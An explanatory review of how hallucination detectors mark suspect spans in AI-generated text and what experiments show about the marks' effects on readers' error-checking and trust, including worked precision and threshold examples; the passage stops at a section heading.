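# Marking suspected hallucinations in AI-generated text, and what the marks do to readers' checking

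## What a flagged span is and how its effect on readers is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A hallucination is a statement that is false or that lacks support in the source it should rest on. To help readers, some interfaces use a program called a detector to score the text for likely errors, then mark the stretches that score badly with a background colour, an underline, a number or a label. Each marked stretch is called a span, and it can be as short as a word or as long as several sentences. Early detectors mostly judged an answer as a whole. In *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that pools human-labelled errors from six datasets, Huang and Lane (2026) argue for judging spans instead, because a verdict on the whole answer doesn't show where the error is, while verdicts on spans allow the sound parts to be kept.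 Even a good detector doesn't guarantee that readers will do anything useful with the marks.

Here is a short invented passage of the kind a chatbot might write. Bold type stands for the marks.

> The Eiffel Tower opened in **1899** as the entrance to a world's fair in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it of **wrought iron**, and it remained the tallest structure in the world until 1950, when the Chrysler Building overtook it.

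The tower opened in 1889, so the mark on the opening date is correct. The mark on "wrought iron" is a false alarm, because the tower is made of wrought iron. The Chrysler Building overtook the tower in 1930, so the unmarked "1950" is a missed error. The mention of the world's fair is accurate and rightly unmarked. Every span in a marked text falls into one of these four cases.

Suppose the detector gave "1899" a score of 0.8, "wrought iron" 0.5 and "1950" 0.3, and the interface marks every span that scores at or above a threshold of 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would mark "1950" too, but probably also several correct phrases. Raising it to 0.6 would remove the false alarm on "wrought iron" but still miss "1950". No threshold gets all three right, because "wrought iron", which is correct, scored higher than "1950", which is wrong. Real detectors routinely score some correct spans above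 wrong ones, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing a mix of false alarms and missed errors.

### Two hundred claims

In a larger example, also invented, a text contains 200 claims, 20 of them wrong. The detector marks 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 | 8 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Right claims | 18 (false alarms) | 162 | 180 |
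| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Recall, the share of wrong claims that the detector marks, is 60%. Precision, the share of marks that sit on wrong claims, is 12 out of 30, or 40%. This detector marks wrong claims six times as readily as right ones and still produces more false alarms than correct marks, because right claims outnumber wrong ones nine to one. In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the share of right claims that get a mark, then

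precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same detector's precision falls to 20% on a text with 4% wrong claims. Error rates do vary that much across the datasets that Huang and Lane pooled, where the average share of hallucinated words ranges from about 4% in answers written from a supplied document to 29% in summaries. Many of those summaries come from older, weaker systems.

Before any marks appear, each of the 200 claims has a 10% chance of being wrong. With the marks, the chance is 40% for a marked claim and 4.7% (8 in 170) for an unmarked one. Most marked claims are therefore correct, but the marks still help readers find errors. A reader who looks up 30 claims would find 12 errors by following the marks and about 3 by picking claims at random.

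The invented detector is realistic. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal activations to spot made-up names, dates and citations. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of correct items, the probes caught between 58% and 72% of the hallucinated ones in long answers. Huang and Lane score detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best of the seven methods they tested got 0.52, and the invented detector would get 0.48. The comparison is loose because their scores are based on words and the example's score is based on claims. Their strongest prompted detector also ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so a newer model may well do better.

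### What the experiments count

The most direct measure of a mark's effect is the catch rate, the share of wrong spans that the reader notices. To compute it, an experimenter has to know which spans are wrong, and the labels can be unreliable. Obeso and colleagues obtained labels from a language model with web search, and a human annotator who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 84%. Huang and Lane looked at the human-labelled errors that their prompted detector had missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the labels, though this figure is rough because another language model did the sorting. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting the errors themselves, as in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with deliberately damaged chains of reasoning.

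An overall catch rate doesn't show whether readers are relying on the detector or still checking for themselves, so marked and unmarked errors need separate rates. Suppose a reader of the 200 claims catches 11 of the 20 errors. If they caught 11 of the 12 marked errors and none of the 8 unmarked ones, they relied on the detector to find errors. If they caught 7 marked and 4 unmarked errors, they were still checking for themselves.

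Readers can also get a high catch rate by rejecting everything, so experimenters measure the accuracy of the final decision too, meaning whether readers accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is again less informative than separate figures for correct and incorrect answers. If marks make readers more suspicious of every answer, accuracy rises on the incorrect answers and falls on the correct ones, and the average may not change. *HoT* (2025) reports the two figures separately, along with the time readers took. It tests a different kind of highlight, one that links an answer to supporting facts in the question, but the same way of reporting can be used for marks on suspected hallucinations.

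Many studies record agreement with the AI instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Measuring the switch fraction requires a two-stage design like the one in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), where participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again.

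Neither fraction shows whether a person was right to switch to the AI's answer. For example, a person might initially disagree with the AI on 20 questions, where the AI is right on 12 and the person is right on 8. Someone who switches on 10 of the 12 and none of the 8 has followed most of the good advice and resisted all of the bad. Someone who switches on 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 8 has the same switch fraction, 50%, but switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting output that is right.

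Marked text gives readers two conflicting pieces of machine advice, the sentence itself and the mark that flags part of it as doubtful. A reader who strikes out the flagged words "wrought iron" disagrees with the text but agrees with the detector, so researchers who report "agreement with the AI" need to specify which one they mean.

Outside checking means consulting something other than the text and its marks. Experimenters can log link clicks and web searches, as well as the time readers spend, but each measure is hard to interpret on its own. Fewer searches may mean that the marks helped readers find the passages that needed checking, or that readers stopped checking the unmarked text.

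Studies also ask readers to rate how much they trust the text, how sure they are of their own answers, and how easy the task felt. Whether a rise in trust is good depends on how accurate the text is. If marks move a reader from believing 70% of the claims to believing 85%, that is an improvement on the 200-claim text, where 90% are right, but a worse result on a text where half are false. Even on the 200-claim text, the claims the reader believes may include the false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, higher trust and agreement were associated with lower error detection. Participants who missed a planted flaw trusted the reasoning about as much as participants trusted reasoning without one.

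These measures do not always change together. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied which part of an answer the uncertainty display referred to. Showing uncertainty on single tokens (words or pieces of words) raised agreement with the AI, with no sign that people got better at detecting errors. Showing it on relations within the answer reduced link clicks and web searches and raised self-reported reliance, but it did not raise agreement, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the drop in checking.

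Better-placed doubt doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they too struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A mark on "1899" has the same limit, since a reader who doubts the date must still find the right one.

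### Acting on a warning, relaxing without one

People who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms met a version of this problem long before chatbots. In 2004 Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the warning comes. Reliance is relaxing when it doesn't, or, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* puts it, taking the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. Both terms describe behaviour and imply nothing about what the person feels. (The word "reliance" is awkward here, since studies of AI advice use it for accepting what the AI says. "Acting on a mark" and "relaxing at a blank" avoid the muddle.)

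Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, show how to measure the two separately. Their participants sorted faulty products from sound ones, at first alone and later with a red or green cue from an imperfect aid. From the hits and false alarms, Wiczorek and Meyer computed each person's cut-off *c*, which is low when someone calls a product faulty on slight evidence and high when they want a lot of it. Then

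compliance = *c*(alone) − *c*(red cue)

reliance = *c*(green cue) − *c*(alone).

An experiment on marked text needs to measure *c*(alone), using a group that reads the text with no marks. Comparing marked and unmarked spans in the same document can show that readers treat them differently, but not whether readers became stricter with the marked spans, laxer with the unmarked ones, or both.

In the 200-claim example, a mark raises the chance of error from 10% to 40%, which is a good reason to check the claim. The absence of a mark roughly halves the chance, to 4.7%, which justifies reading a little less carefully, but nowhere near as casually as one would read verified text. Lowering the detector's threshold would make it safer to relax over unmarked text, but would make marks less worth acting on. Wiczorek and Meyer note that safety-critical industries usually set alarm thresholds very low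 to miss as little as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false.

### What readers do when there are no marks

The effect of marks has to be measured against the checking readers already do. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online between December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

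This is self-reported and probably overstates how much participants verify. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. The team recruited through its university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the participants are hardly a cross-section of the public. Ryser and colleagues cite an industry survey's estimate that 27% of people in Germany verify AI-generated content.

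Chat logs avoid the self-report problem, but they can miscount checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations in recorded conversations. In 28.7% of them, the user visibly questioned the answer by asking for support or disputing it. The logs don't record source clicks or independent browsing, so a user who looked something up and carried on counts as having accepted the answer. A user who typed "are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the system that answers is the one that made the claim.

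The half of survey participants who verify selectively are the most interesting group for anyone designing marks, because they already choose where to look. They choose partly by stakes, and participants described checking answers for a university essay but not for trivia. Much of the rest depends on how an answer seems to them. One said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", which works badly for errors that seem right. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle doubt in long answers, found that very specific details often made readers suspicious, and that in unfamiliar fields they tended to doubt the text as a whole without being able to question particular points. Readers in that position have the most to gain from a mark on a specific passage, but they are also the least able to tell when the mark is in the wrong place.

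## How detector scores are turned into marks on the text

Whether the right text gets marked depends first on what the detector measures. Detectors can't measure truth directly, so they use signals that tend to correlate with it, and each signal fails on different sentences.

### Where the scores come from

Token probability is the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software can record the probability of the one it writes. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) displays these probabilities in a web browser for auditors who don't program, on the grounds that low values indicate a higher risk of hallucination.

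A low probability may also mean only that the model could have worded the same claim in several ways. Suppose a model has written "Rodrigo is a" and gives "footballer" a probability of 0.45, "football" (as in "football player") 0.40 and "soccer" 0.10. Together, the wordings that make him a footballer have a probability of 95%, but the word "footballer" scores the same as a birth year that got 0.45 when all the alternatives were different years. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) watched five regular users of language models check generated text. Four looked at token probabilities, and all four agreed that these couldn't settle whether the model was confident of its meaning. One of them still found the display useful as a rough gauge, reasoning that a text full of low-probability words was probably invented.

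High probabilities can mislead too. Each one depends on the text before it, so once a model has written the wrong first name, the surname that usually follows it can look almost certain.

Another approach is to train a separate model on people's edits to earlier AI output and use it to predict which words in new output people will edit. Researchers have compared these predictions with token probability in code completion. An edit predictor can learn to ignore wording that nobody bothers to change. But people also edit for style, and they don't correct errors they don't notice, so the predictor will tend to assign a low edit probability to errors that readers routinely miss.

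When the text is supposed to be based on a document, the detector can compare the two. Lucas and colleagues include a faithfulness score, which is computed by splitting an answer into single claims and checking each against the retrieved documents. This can catch a false statement to which the model assigned high probability. But it counts a true statement as unsupported if the documents don't mention it, and it accepts a false statement copied from an inaccurate document.

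Checking for agreement among repeated samples requires no document and avoids most of the wording problem. RELIC, an interface by Cheng and colleagues, asks the language model the same question about twenty times and displays one of the answers. It splits that answer into claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" A second model looks for the answer to that question in all the other samples. The software groups replies that mean the same thing ("Spanish", "from Spain") and counts how many samples support the displayed claim, contradict it or don't mention it. A small bar above the keyword shows the result, with blue for support, orange for lack of support and empty space for missing information. Clicking the bar shows the alternatives.

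Ten people tried RELIC on a generated biography of Don Featherstone, the American designer of the pink plastic flamingo. In one session that Cheng and colleagues describe closely, the participant kept the birth year 1936 because more than half of the samples gave it. For the birthplace, most samples gave Leominster, Massachusetts, and one gave Worcester. The participant noticed that Worcester also appeared in the name of a school, became suspicious, and shortened the claim to "born in Massachusetts". Featherstone was born in Worcester, so most of the samples were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a model can be consistently wrong, for example because its information is out of date, and three participants asked for evidence from outside the model.

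Participants liked RELIC, but the study had no comparison group and didn't score whether their corrections were right. They disagreed about what the bars meant. Some deleted any claim that was absent from most samples, while others kept such claims as long as nothing contradicted them. One participant enjoyed editing the text until every orange bar turned blue, which is slightly worrying because users can turn a bar blue by making a claim vaguer instead of correcting it.

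The simplest signal is the model's own stated confidence. *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype built around it. The software prompts ChatGPT to rate its answer from 0 to 100, and separately to fact-check it and quote any errors or subjective statements, which the interface highlights. In a test on 128 questions, the prototype reported problems in 24 of the 38 wrong answers, but also in 28 of the 90 right ones, partly because it counted subjective statements as hallucinations. It also displayed an overall confidence score, half of which came from the self-rating. That score averaged 83.8 on right answers and 82.4 on wrong ones, so it was close to useless for telling them apart.

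HILL used GPT-3.5, and newer models may rate their own answers more accurately. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* warns that current methods of estimating uncertainty are often still overconfident when the answer is wrong.

### From a score to a mark

Token probabilities need converting before anyone can use them, because models write tokens and people read words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* sets out one method. The software discards punctuation and formatting symbols, averages the logarithms of the probabilities of a word's pieces, and turns the average into an uncertainty score *u*. For a word with *n* pieces,

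*u* = 1 − exp((ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If a word has three pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, their logarithms are about −0.105, −0.916 and −0.357, which average −0.459. Since exp(−0.459) is 0.63, *u* is about 0.37.

Averaging keeps long words from getting high uncertainty scores just because they have more pieces. Multiplying the three probabilities together, which gives the probability of the whole word, would produce 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.75. But averaging also dilutes uncertainty concentrated in one piece. If the first piece of a name has a probability of 0.3 and the next two have 0.99 each, *u* is 0.34, whereas a single-piece name with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.70. The choice of name was equally uncertain in both cases, but the first piece of the longer name nearly determined the rest.

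The interface then marks every word whose *u* reaches the threshold. In an invented set of scores for a sentence about Featherstone, "designed" gets 0.55 because "created" or "invented" would have fit equally well. "1936" gets 0.45, "Leominster" gets the 0.37 worked out above, and all the other words score below 0.2.

| Threshold | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Featherstone, who designed the plastic flamingo, was born in Leominster in 1936. |
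| 0.5 | Featherstone, who **designed** the plastic flamingo, was born in Leominster in 1936. |
| 0.4 | Featherstone, who **designed** the plastic flamingo, was born in Leominster in **1936**. |
| 0.3 | Featherstone, who **designed** the plastic flamingo, was born in **Leominster** in **1936**. |

As in the Eiffel Tower passage, no threshold marks only the error, because the first mark to appear is on a harmless choice of verb and the second is on a correct year.

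Some interfaces let readers adjust the threshold for marking text. The token display in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* does this, and also shows a word's exact score when the reader hovers over it. Leiser and colleagues showed nine people mock-ups with a slider that set the minimum confidence the answer had to have. Five named the slider among the most helpful features, though another participant called it "more of a toy". The team left it out of the working prototype because they weren't sure how to implement it. A slider makes readers choose between more false alarms and more missed errors, usually without knowing how often the detector is wrong.

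### How the marks look

The designer also has to choose how much text each mark covers. Even a sentence can be too much, because it may contain several claims. Cheng and colleagues give an example about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández that contains five, about his nationality, profession, position, club and league. Marks on single words are more precise, but some errors don't belong to a single word. In "Paris is north of London", the mistake could be in either place name or in the direction.

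Marking only the suspect spans keeps the page cleaner, but readers can't tell whether unmarked text was scored and found fine or never scored. RELIC's software failed to pick out the flamingo, which Featherstone is best known for, so no bar appeared there, though the reader could select the words and request one. Colouring everything removes that ambiguity, but it gives spans that seem sound a green background. Green suggests more strongly than a blank that the text is correct, so it is more misleading when the detector has missed an error.

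The size of a mark also affects how noticeable it is. Cheng and colleagues rejected a design that stretched each bar across its keyword because longer keywords stood out more, whatever their scores. Background colour has the same defect, since a doubtful eight-word phrase gets far more red than a wrong two-digit number.

In the interviews for HILL, six of the nine participants named links to sources among the most helpful features. Participants rated colour and underlining far above hedged wording such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", which some of them overlooked. However, several people mistook underlining for a link or a typing error. Participants liked numerical confidence scores but couldn't tell what a figure like 70% was based on.

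Leiser and colleagues evaluated the finished HILL prototype with an online survey of 17 people and with five other participants who watched videos of the system and gave interviews. On a seven-point scale, survey participants agreed more strongly that HILL's interface drew attention to possible hallucinations (6.7) than that ChatGPT's did (3.7). They were also less critical of statements that HILL presented as fact (3.8 against 5.1), which Leiser and colleagues recognised as a risk if the detector misses something. The researchers did not measure what anyone did with the marks.

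### Graded or on/off

A threshold hides the differences between scores on the same side of it. With a threshold of 0.4, "Leominster" at 0.37 is left unmarked, just like a word at 0.01. A graded display would give "Leominster" a pale tint and let the reader decide how much attention it deserves.

Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tested graded marks on images in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*. Online participants searched satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants. A neural network scored every part of each photograph, and participants saw either the plain image, red boxes around the places that scored above 0.5, or red shading that grew stronger with the score.

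In one experiment, 90 participants could keep trying until they found the restaurant or gave up. They found 44% of the restaurants in plain photographs, 63% with boxes and 71% with shading. Shading helped more than boxes even when the network had scored the restaurant below 0.5, where a threshold discards the evidence. But when there was no restaurant, participants searched longer before giving up with shading (11.3 seconds) than with boxes (9.6 seconds).

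The advantage shrank in a stricter version with another 90 participants, who got no feedback until they had submitted an answer. With shading, they found 34% of the restaurants, compared with 29% with boxes and 18% in plain images. Both kinds of highlighting also led people to report more restaurants that weren't there. Shading was only marginally better than boxes (p = 0.057) on *d*′, which accounts for both hits and false positives, but both were clearly better than plain images.

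Shading also had an advantage when detectors were poor. In an earlier experiment, 41 people searched for the digit 2 in a grid of handwritten numbers, helped by simulated detectors. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, the worst detector missed 36% of the targets and wrongly marked 36% of the other digits. People still found more targets with graded marks than with on/off marks, though the effects were small to medium.

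Assuming the same for text would be risky. Shading in an image works partly by drawing the eye, and the evidence that a building is a McDonald's is right there in the photograph, while the evidence about a shaded date is usually somewhere else. People can also search an image without taking in every part of it in order, but tinted words are in the middle of sentences they are trying to read.

### Six designs against plain text

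Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, compared several of these choices on text. They ran two experiments, each with 104 employees of IBM, and tested three styles of marking:

- colouring every part of the answer on a scale from red (probably wrong) to green (probably right)
- colouring only the parts that scored below a threshold
- underlining every part in colour and printing its score as a number

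Each style came in a version that scored whole phrases and a version that scored single terms, mostly words, which makes six designs.

In the first experiment, all participants saw the same question, about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and an answer with a source text beside it. The instructions told them to treat the source as accurate. Do and colleagues wrote the answer themselves so that about half of it was wrong, and assigned the scores by hand. Participants rated the unmarked version first, then learned what the scores meant and rated the six marked versions of the same text.

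The second experiment used a medical question and a human-resources question, and each participant saw one. This time the team took a correct answer from a language model and edited errors into it. Software then scored each part of the edited answer by how similar in meaning it was to the matching part of the correct one. A detector in real use has no correct answer to compare with, so these marks were probably better than readers would normally get. The scores clustered near the top of the scale, so the team adjusted the colour boundaries to spread the scores across the colours. The colour of a mark therefore depends on both the score and where the designer puts the boundaries.

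The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7. Arrows show which designs differed significantly from plain text, and in which direction.

| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Phrases, all coloured | 3.31 ↑ | 3.67 ↑ | 4.74 ↑ | 5.03 |
| Phrases, only suspect ones coloured | 3.22 ↑ | 3.38 ↑ | 4.53 | 4.58 |
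| Phrases, with numbers | 3.21 ↑ | 3.55 ↑ | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Words, all coloured | 3.62 ↑ | 3.34 ↑ | 4.72 ↑ | 4.23 ↓ |
| Words, only suspect ones coloured | 3.49 ↑ | 3.18 ↑ | 4.88 ↑ | 4.44 |
| Words, with numbers | 3.54 ↑ | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 ↓ |

Trust rose with all six designs in the first experiment and with five in the second. Three designs also made checking seem easier in the first experiment. In the second, colouring every phrase again made it seem easier, but none of the three gains was significant. Colouring every word made checking seem significantly easier than with plain text in the first experiment but significantly harder in the second, and numbers on every word were rated worst for ease of checking.

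Do and colleagues suggest that clutter explains the reversal. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, compared with 17 in the medical answer and 39 in the human-resources one, and one participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read. Another possible explanation is that a smaller share of the marked terms was wrong in the second experiment. Both are plausible, but the experiments differed in too many ways for the results to separate them. The safest conclusion is that a word-level display that works on a short answer may get in the way on a long one.

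Participants' preferences were more consistent. In both experiments they ranked colouring every phrase first among the phrase designs. When the second group ranked all seven versions together, they placed it clearly above the other six, with plain text and numbered words tied for last. The evidence supports Do and colleagues' recommendation to colour every phrase where user preference is the main aim, but only the first experiment supports their broader claim that this makes an answer easier to check.

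The rise in trust is harder to interpret. The marked answer was no better than the plain one, and in the first experiment about half of it was wrong. Participants rated their trust in "the AI system that generated the response", and they may well have judged the writer and the detector together as one product. A product that points out its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Trust also stayed below the midpoint of the scale for every design, so these participants were hardly gullible. They always saw the plain text first, so some of the change could come from seeing the material again or from having just heard an explanation of a helpful new feature.

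Do and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that marks calibrate trust, bringing it closer to the level the system's accuracy justifies. They divided participants by how accurate each had judged the plain answer. Those who had thought it accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, and those who had thought it inaccurate trusted it more. In their interpretation, the first group learned of errors they had overlooked, and the second saw that the marks agreed with their own judgement.

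The split was exploratory, and the groups were very unequal. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer as accurate, compared with 87 and 91 who hadn't. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

In the first experiment, average trust rose from 2.6 for plain text to 3.4 across the six designs. As a rough illustration, suppose the marks affected everyone equally, and only half of a person's distance from the average carried over from one rating to the next. Someone who gave the plain text a 5, which is 2.4 points above average, would then rate the marked text 1.2 points above its average, at 4.6. Someone who gave the plain text a 2 would rate the marked text 3.1. The first person's rating falls and the second's rises, though neither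 has learned anything about particular errors. Do and colleagues split people by perceived accuracy rather than trust, but the two were related. A control group that rated the plain text several times would have shown how much ratings shift without marks. Adding an answer with no errors would have tested calibration more directly, since well-calibrated readers should end up trusting it more than the half-wrong one.

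Neither experiment measured whether participants caught more errors. Participants rated how easy it would be to judge the answer's accuracy with a reliable source beside it, but they didn't have to identify the false statements. After the plain version, they weren't asked again how accurate they thought the answer was.

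## Whether readers catch more errors when the errors are marked

The strongest evidence for marks comes from two experiments that recorded what people did about errors in the text, not just their ratings. One had online workers choose between cars, and the other involved business researchers at the consultancy Accenture.

### Choosing between two cars

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and having to buy one of two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length.

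A single wrong measurement can reverse the answer to a question like this. Suppose one car has 90 cubic feet of cargo space and is 190 inches long, while a second has 63 cubic feet and is 182 inches long. The ratios of space to length are 0.47 and 0.35, so the first car is better. If a search tool gives the first car's space as 47 cubic feet, the figure with the seats up, that car's ratio drops to 0.25 and the second car seems better.

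Their first experiment showed that people often miss such an error without help. Ninety participants compared five pairs of cars, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, both groups nearly always chose correctly (92% with ordinary search and 95% with AI), and the AI group took about half as long per task. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool tended to give the seats-up figure. On that pair, 93% of the ordinary search group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

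Of the 51 people in the AI group, all 27 who got inaccurate information from the tool chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got accurate information chose the right one. Whether the tool made the error depended partly on luck. Among those who asked it only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question as the task worded it, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. At the end, the AI group rated its results as reliable as the ordinary search group rated its own.

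In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw plain answers, and another saw a measurement in red if the model had given its number a token probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, plus green on every measurement above 50%. Spatharioti and colleagues had also piloted schemes with more than two colours and found them less effective, so the advantage of graded shading in image searches may not carry over to numbers in text.

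The tool mostly gave correct measurements for the first two pairs, and all three groups did well on them. The tool often made mistakes on the third pair.

| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car, third pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries per pair, first two pairs | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries, third pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability of results (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
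| Rated search experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both kinds of marking at least doubled accuracy on the third pair. Spatharioti and colleagues attribute most of the gain to people who saw text marked in red and asked the tool again. Their best evidence comes from participants who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars. Without marks, 19 people did this on the second and third pairs, and only 2 of them asked a meaningful follow-up question on either, although the tool's answer was right for the second pair and wrong for the third. With marks, 5 out of 24 followed up on the second pair and 15 out of 31 on the third. The marks therefore prompted a little more checking when the tool was right and a lot more when it was wrong, though 16 of the 31 people who saw the wrong answer with marks still didn't ask again.

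The extra checking took time. On the third pair, both marked groups were significantly slower than the unmarked group, though Spatharioti and colleagues don't give the difference in minutes. On the first two pairs, the red-and-green group was also slightly slower than the unmarked group, while the red-only group was not clearly different. Green marks seem to have added little, since the five-point gap in accuracy between the two marked groups comes to about two people if the groups were about equal in size.

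None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. The group without marks rated the results 4.1 out of 5 for reliability, even though three-quarters of its members had just chosen the wrong car. People who saw marks were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had about 40 people. By a standard calculation, the gain from red marks alone could be between 6 and 48 percentage points. The practical value also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If one question in ten were like the third pair, and the marks still worked as well, overall accuracy would rise by about three percentage points.

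### Why the marks worked so well

Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for the errors to have low confidence. They used GPT-3, an older model that gave access to token probabilities, and put the true measurements into the tool's hidden instructions for every query except the first one about the third pair. When the measurements were in the instructions, the model only had to copy them, so it gave them high probabilities. For the remaining query, it had to produce the numbers from what it had learned in training, and it often produced wrong numbers to which it gave low probabilities.

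In effect, the colours separated copied numbers from recalled ones. A model without access to a source has to recall every number, so its probabilities separate right from wrong much less cleanly. The seats-up figure from the first experiment could easily get a high probability, because it is a real measurement of the right car. Spatharioti and colleagues add that training a model on people's preferences can make its probabilities a poorer guide to correctness. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on one way of scoring spans, also raises the danger that readers will assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The car experiment is good evidence about well-placed marks, but it can't show what happens when the marks miss an error.

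The setup also made asking again unusually effective. The hidden instructions contained the true measurements from the second query onwards, so anyone who doubted a red number could ask the same tool again and get the right one. Some of the improvement therefore came from the tool becoming more accurate after the first query. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake, and a mark would probably help less in that case.

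Having only two options also makes the task easier. A reader who sees a red number and picks the other car may be right without learning the true measurement. The follow-up queries suggest this wasn't the main way readers reached the right answer, but it could account for some of the correct choices.

Despite these advantages, 42% of the red-and-green group and 47% of the red-only group still chose the wrong car. Participants received a flat $5 with no bonus for accuracy, and some may have thought their job was to repeat what the tool told them. Spatharioti and colleagues argue that better incentives might change how much people over-rely on the tool overall, but probably not the differences between groups. That prediction seems too confident, because people with more at stake might check more even without marks, leaving less for the marks to improve.

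The technology has also changed since the first experiment, which took place in spring 2023. The work first circulated that July as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). At the time, the researchers could not connect a model to web search and give participants links to its sources. Someone who sees a suspicious number in a current AI search tool may be able to open a source with one click.

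The results were less encouraging in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where marking uncertain tokens increased people's agreement with the AI but not their detection of errors. The token marks also didn't change people's confidence in their own final answers, whereas showing uncertainty about relations or the whole answer lowered it. Spatharioti and colleagues may have seen better results because they marked only the measurements, which decided the answer, while a token display can mark any uncertain word. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

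### Errors and omissions at Accenture

In *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Renée Gosline of MIT and a group at Accenture tested marks on a longer and more realistic task. Business research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts that produced it, and could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any other sources.

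The marks came in three colours. Orange meant that a statement might be untrue and that the writer should consider removing or replacing it. Blue text below the draft listed things in the prompt that were missing from the output. Purple marked text that matched the prompt and information in databases or public sources, suggesting it was correct. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw no marks. Gosline and colleagues told participants that the marks represented a hypothetical tool, and produced them with a mixture of software and human input. They left some errors unmarked on purpose.

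The control group, which saw no marks, missed 31% more errors than readers who saw marks in one summary and 10% more in the other. The difference was larger for omissions. The control group detected 17% of them, while the group that saw all three colours detected 48% and the group that saw only orange and blue detected 54%.

Omissions are hard to catch because there is nothing in the text to mark. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Finding the missing precedent means redoing the research. The blue list at Accenture avoided this problem because the prompt said what the summary should contain, but it couldn't have revealed an important fact that the prompt left out.

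The group with all three colours took 43% longer than the control group on one summary and 61% longer on the other. For the group with only orange and blue marks, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gosline and colleagues conclude that marking only errors and omissions gives a better balance of accuracy and speed. That fits the results, but a non-significant difference doesn't show that the marks didn't slow readers down, and the article doesn't include the size of the difference.

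Gosline and colleagues explain the benefit as "friction", meaning that marks interrupt fast, automatic reading and make people think more deliberately. A simpler explanation is that the marks showed people where to look. The omission results favour this explanation, since the group with all three colours spent much longer than the control group but found no more omissions than the group with two colours. If slowing down were the main benefit, the slowest group should have found the most. A fairer test would slow readers by the same amount without showing them where the problems are.

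### What the Accenture article leaves out

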